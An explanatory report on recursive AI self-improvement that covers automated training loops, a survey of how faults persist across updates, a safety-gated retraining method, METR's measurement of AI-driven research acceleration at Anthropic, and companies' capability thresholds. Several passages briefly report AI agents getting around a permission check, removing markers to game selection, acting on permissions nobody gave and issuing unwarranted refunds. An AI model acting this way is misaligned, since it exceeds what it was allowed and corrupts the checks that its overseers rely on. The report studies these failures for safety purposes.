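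The other prompt repairs were much weaker. Reminding an agent that its memories were only for reference restored about 12 of the 45 points it had lost.

### A loop that trained a larger model

Changing a harness takes far fewer resources than training a model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had agents carry out post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills, on a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. People wrote the initial training setup, and the agents then ran for four rounds over several weeks with no human intervention.

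In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked setup. One left the setup unchanged, to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round, but it could not edit the fixed rules it worked under. In an earlier design, specialised agents passed unfinished work to one another like a human team. That design failed because unnoticed variations built up along with the intended changes.

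The final model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 in June 2026. The path to that score is more informative than the ranking:

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

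In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mainly by training on one type of puzzle where performance was weak, but the leaderboard score barely changed. For round 4, the coordinating agent stopped asking for a higher internal score and looked for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score.

Shi and colleagues are a little generous in presenting this reversal as a discovery by the loop, which they say revised its own idea of what counts as evidence. People had already written fixed rules that required the coordinating agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent worked out only how to respond. Without the outside score, round 3 would have looked like the loop's greatest success.

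The loop also used the leaderboard to guide its search, so 0.86 isn't a result on an untouched test. Shi and colleagues call the work "frontier" training, but the performance claim rests on one small model, one competition and one campaign that nobody has repeated. They also ran the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human result for comparison. They report no safety tests. Most importantly, although this is automated AI research, the model the agents trained never joined the agents doing the training.

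### Six ways for a fault to persist

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues, counts a failure as a risk of self-improvement only if the system stores it, reuses it or trains on it. Its running example is a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. An agent that saves the workaround as a reusable skill may use it in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs could learn it too.

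The survey describes six forms that such risks take, which can overlap:

- Intent drift: an agent's priorities move away from its intended goal. A research agent might come to value publishable findings over checking whether they hold up.
- Error accumulation and amplification: later changes build on earlier mistakes. An agent writes an inaccurate summary, turns it into a skill, and takes the skill's apparent success as confirmation.
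- Experience contamination: false or incomplete information gets into the memory. An agent may remember being given permission that nobody gave, and act on it.
- Safety-property erosion: a protection weakens while performance improves. A model might become more capable after further training but less reliable at refusing harmful requests.
- Evaluator drift and selection distortion: the standard for choosing changes shifts, or was biased from the start. If developers revise an automatic judge using outputs it approved earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots.
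- Risk inheritance and propagation: a fault passes to later systems. In work on "subliminal learning", a model picked up a trait from another model's data even though the data did not openly express it.

Earlier experiments showed problems similar to some of these. The customer service agent's refunds look like contamination, and the agent that removed the markers benefited from distorted selection.

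Gong and colleagues warn in their survey that many of the studies they cite examine a single round of training and do not by themselves establish drift across successive updates. If several descendants of a model have the same fault, each may have acquired it separately instead of inheriting it.

To measure a change in safety, the survey recommends holding the judge and the test conditions fixed:

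Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*)

Here r is the measured risk of one kind of harm, Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ are the system before and after an update, J\* is the fixed judge and E\* is the fixed environment. A positive result means measured risk rose. If the judge and conditions stay the same, the changes over a series of updates add up to the difference between the last system and the first. A developer can therefore use the same measure to compare a new version with the original, which is the precaution that follows from the compounding argument.

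### A fixed test for every change

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison into a loop meant to make a model safer. The loop accepts a new version of the model only if that version passes a fixed test, which they call a gate. Their paper doesn't address the misevolution study or the September survey, but its design is one possible answer to both.

In each round, automated attackers try to get harmful answers out of the current model. An AI agent, GPT-4o, then helps to choose training methods and data that might stop the successful attacks. The system tries several combinations cheaply and trains the most promising at full scale. A candidate passes the gate only if it meets three conditions:

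- Harmful requests succeed less often than they did against the current model, on a panel of 128 requests.
- The share of 50 harmless requests that the candidate answers fully is no more than three percentage points below the original model's.
- Its accuracy at following instructions, on 50 prompts, is also no more than three points below the original's.

The safest candidate that passes becomes the model for the next round. If none passes, the loop stops and keeps the current model. Two of the conditions compare candidates with the original model, so usefulness on those panels cannot fall by three points in every round.

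The gate did reject candidates. In one recorded case, a version of the Qwen model resisted more attacks than the original but scored 92 percent on instructions, against the original's 98. Further training raised the score to 96, and the system accepted that version. The test had 50 prompts, each worth two points, so the accepted version passed only two more prompts than the rejected one.

Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. For each model, it accepted one to three rounds, then stopped because no further candidate passed. The main outside test was X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and was not used in training. On average, its success rate fell from 86.01 to 31.45 percent. The lowest rate among four leading commercial and open models was 56.69 percent, for GPT-5.6-Luna. The trained models mostly kept their performance on ordinary tasks, though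 instruction accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points on the full benchmark.

These are large improvements, but a fixed test can detect declines only in what it measures, and the gate had no questions on reasoning or specialist knowledge. One of the four models, Ministral, passed even though its score fell from 71.21 to 66.16 percent on a test of scientific reasoning and from 73.40 to 70.10 percent on a test of knowledge. A safety property that nobody thought to include could decline in the same way. The gate's panels also consist entirely of written answers, so an agent could pass while becoming more willing to misuse its tools.

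The scoring can also miss harmful responses. GPT-4o rated each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Yet its instructions define a 4 as a response that already includes explicitly prohibited content. A model that moved from fully harmful answers to partly harmful ones would therefore look safe. GPT-4o also judged the X-Teaming results, so any flaw in its scoring could affect that test too.

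A change can also pass the gate by chance. A candidate can satisfy the safety condition by resisting one more request out of 128, and a loop that tries many candidates has many opportunities to find one that passes by luck. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that single runs cannot establish statistical significance. They also acknowledge that some of the gate's panels overlap with their final tests, so those results are not independent evidence. The X-Teaming result is more convincing because it avoids this overlap.

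### What carries over to frontier training

Even in a small experiment, one agent that removed its markers is enough to refute the idea that a loop will always improve whatever it appears to improve. The exact rates are much less likely to hold for other models. Shao and colleagues' figures describe particular models from 2025, and a newer model may refuse more requests or find gaps in a test that an older one would miss. Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks, since X-Teaming succeeded more than half the time against each of the four leading models in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

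Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can repeat a five-minute experiment on a tiny model until chance differences average out. When every repeat is an expensive full training run lasting weeks, a self-improvement loop has to choose between training recipes on little evidence, so it is more likely to keep a change that did better only by chance. But a company that spends that much on a run can afford to have people examine the result closely.

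The largest gap in these experiments is that no model trained a successor that then trained another, with each model's values shaping the next. They therefore can't show how fast errors in values would compound. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved agents edited later ones, but the underlying language model stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues changed the model's weights, but GPT-4o guided the training throughout. The nearest thing to such a chain is inside AI companies, where models already write much of the code for their successors.

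## How fast AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside measurement of such a chain. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI.

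Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR used benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models), employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them.

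Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team disagreed on some points.

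Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR published its estimate of how fast the benchmark scores rose, but most of its reasons for crediting AI with the increase are missing, which makes that conclusion harder to check than the estimate.

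### An acceleration factor of about two

METR's central estimate is an acceleration factor of about 2, meaning that AI capabilities were progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

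The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025, the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic's models gain about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

People outside the company cannot see part of this increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier given a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, its published report on that model's testing. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

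Other choices of data and method give other answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's alternative analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
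| Toby Ord's reading, which allows for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |

Most of METR's alternative analyses gave a figure near 2, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The lower figure with other companies' models has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, so that some of its gain came from doing what they had already done. Or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were.

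The philosopher Ord objects to how people read the trend line. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. One unusually high result late in the series makes the line look steeper even if the underlying pace has barely changed. Ord's factor of 1.4 is still an acceleration, but a much smaller one.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that was not redacted. That fairly describes how METR reached its view, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a better reply in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He grants that someone who sees only the public models can argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but he thinks the internal models'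 scores rule that out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to test METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

METR itself raised two further doubts. The first is that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. For example, if a company gained 10 points a year in that period and gains 19 now, it has sped up by a factor of 1.9, but measured against a normal pace of 13 points a year, the factor is below 1.5. The second is that the index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, and work without clear answers may not have sped up as much.

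Benchmarks could also understate how much AI progress has sped up. METR observed that AI scores on mathematics benchmarks were not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems had begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark can miss such progress when its questions are too easy or too few.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the faster pace. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it was already doing so before October 2025, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up. Ord's point about Mythos can still be correct, because a company can put an unusually large share of steadily growing compute into a single run.

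METR considered whether a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explained why it had lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. On a simple reading, the rate rose by 90 percent, and AI contributed about 70 percentage points of that rise. Without AI's contribution, the rate would have been roughly 1.2 times its old level.

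Some of the reasons for the 80 percent estimate were not redacted. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own area. One described finding promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But the timing is only weak evidence for the estimate, since METR itself thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

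The employees' own estimates of their speed were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had said about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

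METR (2026) ran its own survey on AI use and warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, because the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It found such a speedup in the autumn.

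A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
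2. Software improvements need experiments as well as researchers. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. To make output two or three times as high with the same compute, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

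The result is close to the employees' twelvefold estimate, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. She also calls her figure very uncertain, because it depends heavily on the weight given to labour in the second step, which she set at half for simplicity. If the weight were two-thirds, researchers would need to be only about three to five times as productive at that step.

### Anthropic's own measurements

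Anthropic had published its own figures before METR's assessment. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described a change from people driving every step of AI development to people delegating a growing share of it. Anthropic wrote that if the trend went far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It said this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

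By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Free Press Journal reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Both figures measure the quantity of code, which is a poor guide to progress. A researcher might run ten times as many experiments and learn little more if most of them test minor variations of the same idea.

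In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate AI contributions.

The share of work led by AI jumped from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but "leading" a piece of work is different from making the most important contributions. METR's interviewees said that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions were only beginning to appear. A company can give AI many routine projects before giving it one that changes how the next model works.

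Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* questioned the June figures, raising the possibility of marketing hype and arguing that faster development would need more computing power before any company risked losing control of its models. METR, an outside group, has since examined Anthropic's data and found an acceleration that faster growth in compute does not explain, which answers part of this criticism. Faster development still depends on compute, because even a much better researcher needs machines to run experiments.

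Money may link the two, since higher revenue pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose even without either company growing faster.

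Anthropic's public figures may also have been too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic had written in the report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

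The difference between "less than 2" and 1.97 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) quotes, in Ukrainian translation, a more worrying admission from the documents Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing. The company wrote that in the past it had not detected a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Any restriction that depends on a company noticing when its research speeds up would have to allow for that delay.

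### Research that no program can mark

If AI had become good at every part of research, agents should be able to answer an open research question on their own. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations", which gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

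The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either research question.

This design avoids two weaknesses of other tests. Narrow tasks with automatic marking leave out the choice of what to try next, and anonymous peer review of AI-written papers is overstretched and depends partly on luck. Graders who have spent months on the same question can recognise a superficial answer, but they might also undervalue a good approach that differs from their own. Two papers are also too few to give a success rate.

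METR found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests, which both require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check.

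Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps explain the contrast because it depends on automatic checks. Code and mathematics allow such checks, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because people there choose the questions and AI systems help them work through the answers. A model that is good at engineering but poor at judgement can still save them a great deal of time. But if people have to choose every direction, their judgement may become the slowest part of the process and limit how much AI can speed up research, however quickly Claude runs the experiments. The internal models that METR studied are also newer than the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' July paper, and may already have better judgement.

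### When a loop speeds up by itself

A loop can make research faster without making it keep getting faster. A simple model shows the difference. Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be its research effort. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R

The number b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, R/A^b. If b is positive, the same effort therefore produces a smaller percentage gain as the software improves.

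Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that better software produces more of it, so R is proportional to A. With k as a constant, the growth rate becomes

growth rate = k × A^(1−b)

If b is below 1, growth speeds up as A rises, because the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty. If b is exactly 1, the two cancel out and growth is steady. If b is above 1, each improvement still helps with the next, but growth slows down.

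Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the months needed for each doubling are:

| Doubling | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |

With b = 0.5, a three-month safety review takes a quarter as long as the software's first doubling. The fifth doubling takes only three months, the same as the review, and the reviewers fall further behind with every doubling after that. With b = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the fifth takes 16 years. The loop is equally closed in both cases, with AI doing all the research.

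Taken literally, the first column reaches infinity after about 41 months because the doubling time shrinks toward zero. No real loop could do this, because of the limits on training time and experiments that Forethought's researchers identified.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that effort rises in proportion to A. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's calculation, and computing power stays fixed. Effort then grows only with the square root of A, and growth speeds up only if b is below 0.5. At b = 0.5, every doubling takes the same 12 months. A company with plenty of brilliant AI systems doing research but no new computers might therefore see steady progress under conditions that would otherwise produce an explosion.

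### Whether Anthropic's loop has reached that point

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They distinguish it from a feedback loop, which most technologies have, and from full automation of AI research, which some people treat as sufficient. The b = 2 column shows why full automation may not be enough. For each of their economic models, they derive the condition under which self-sustaining acceleration would arise.

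METR's result makes such an acceleration at Anthropic more plausible but doesn't establish it. The definition requires computing power to be held constant, but Anthropic's kept growing throughout the period, even if its growth did not speed up. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how the pace of progress would have changed without that growth.

A factor of 2 also means that progress is faster than it was, but it may not still be speeding up. If a new tool made every researcher permanently three times as productive, the pace would rise once and then gradually fall back as ideas became harder to find. A self-sustaining loop would push the pace higher with each generation of models. A year of data with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't reliably distinguish a factor that stays at 1.9 from one that climbs from 1.6 to 2.2.

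Cotra makes the best case for drawing a stronger conclusion from the result. She argues that once progress is twice as fast, easy ideas run out twice as fast, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for it. AI then has to contribute more each month just to maintain the new pace. If she is right, even a speedup that stays at a factor of 2 would be a sign that AI's contribution is growing. The longer Anthropic keeps up this pace without faster growth in compute, the harder it becomes to explain the speedup as a single gain from better tools.

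METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also could not rule out a much greater acceleration within six months.

Forecasters had not expected even the first doubling. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks, had predicted a speedup factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. After reading METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. His error is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but a weaker reason to trust predictions of fast progress, which extrapolate from one company and one year.

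On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of that month that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Anthropic could best help readers judge that claim by publishing the gain from each successive model, alongside the computing power and staff time that went into it. If the gains per month kept rising while those inputs grew no faster than before, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger.

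## The thresholds companies set for automated AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a rule that applies when AI doubles the pace of its progress, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met this condition. The policy is one of several documents in which AI companies state what safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. The companies write these documents themselves, do most of the measuring, and make nearly all of the judgments about whether a threshold has been met.

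### How an if-then policy works

Such a policy consists of statements of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". The company tests its models for X, the capability threshold, and holds back any model that reaches it until Y is ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

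Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the third level of protection in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic released it under that level because evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

A company that tests its models every six months can miss up to six months of progress, so it has to set its warning threshold at least that far below the dangerous level. If its research then becomes twice as fast, it will make a year's progress at the old pace in six months, and the margin will be only half as large as it should be. Faster research therefore also weakens the other thresholds in the policy, including those for weapons.

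Automated AI research doesn't fit the if-then form well. A bioweapons evaluation tests one model, but the pace of research depends on the whole company, including its computers, staff and several generations of models. Keeping a model from the public, like releasing it in stages, also doesn't stop a self-improvement loop inside the company.

### What each company measures

Anthropic's policy has two routes to the threshold. One is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out its conditions:

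- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
- The baseline takes account of both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
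- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration is likely.

Including the fastest earlier period addresses METR's concern that progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic also distinguishes this doubling in the pace of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which Cotra estimates would speed up progress by much less.

OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement, called High and Critical, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind distinguished accelerating AI research from fully automating it in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Later versions of both documents may differ.

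| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Two years' progress in one, with AI a substantial cause | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Ability of a model | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
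| Who judges | Anthropic, which seeks outside review of its risk reports | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |
| What a crossing requires | More monitoring, security and alignment testing | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger protection of weights, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

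OpenAI's Critical level requires the toughest response, but its speed test requires a much larger speedup than the others. A company that doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's speed test and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Google DeepMind doesn't define "substantially" with a number, so the people applying its test have the most room for interpretation.

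### Version 3.0 and the pause pledge

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

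Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separated the measures it would take alone from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Zinner reports that Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

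The company now aims to base each decision on a strong argument about the risk instead of a fixed rule that triggers automatically. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its further plans. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can veto major advances in capability.

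Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time. He also sees a tension within the document, because its recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep things safe. If Anthropic does less, its measures are insufficient by its own account. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic doesn't at least match the rules it wants for everyone.

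Anthropic could fairly defend its limited plan by saying that one company can't create an industry-wide safeguard alone. But the plan doesn't replace the pledge to pause, which was valuable because it would apply even when pausing hurt the company's business. Fierce competition is the most likely reason that pausing would hurt it.

Anthropic had retreated from a commitment before version 3.0. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would warn of it, before its models reached the third. Obsolete found in May 2025 that the policy gave general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests, although Claude Opus 4 had already triggered the third. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF but not in the main list of revisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the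 company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR also criticised Anthropic's staff survey and asked the company for indicators that would give earlier warning.

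Anthropic had reached the right answer on evidence that METR thought inadequate, and the same evidence might not have revealed the risks of a more dangerous model. This was awkward for a policy that had just replaced a fixed rule with argument.

By August it was harder to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In that month's risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still placed itself below it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than its models had caused the speedup in 2025, though it thought the models had been important in sustaining it. In its November review, which gave the figure of 1.97, METR accepted that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not, a qualification that many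 summaries omit.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks in filings with the American securities regulator. Three versions of one passage followed in about two weeks:

- 26 October. Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- 2 November. It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It had not found any current model to be over the line.
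- 10 November. It stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which covers the company's expected progress rather than one model. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra had judged from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

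The best feature of this threshold is that it lets a company act on a forecast. A benchmark score for a finished model reflects research done months earlier, and by the time several scores establish a trend, the faster research has already produced more models. A company that waits for proof will therefore add its safeguards late. But a threshold met by forecast is harder to check. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic would not let it discuss, and that the filing does not identify the models, the expected size of the acceleration or its timing.

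The condition that AI must be a substantial cause is also open to dispute. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more of itself. In strong recursion, it plans and builds its successor on its own. Railways were weakly recursive because they carried the materials for more railways, and nobody thought they were out of control. On this view, Anthropic's speedup is good evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion.

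The newsletter also makes a more technical objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but writing code, designing experiments and generating data all use inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, which companies have expanded enormously. If Anthropic's research sped up because it ran far more copies of Claude, it is debatable whether the cause was AI or computing power, and the threshold treats the two differently. The distinction matters less for safety, because people have the same amount of extra work to check, whether a better model or more copies of an old one produced it.

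### After the crossing

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. At this threshold, the company plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. It wants its internal testers to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. 80,000 Hours describes the required security as strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

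It is unclear how much of this was ready on 10 November. Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis McCandlish had promised was also to cover where the company stood in relation to the policy, along with new safety and security measures. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the 2 November filing, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight. The company was considering revising the policy to ensure that people stayed in control of frontier model development.

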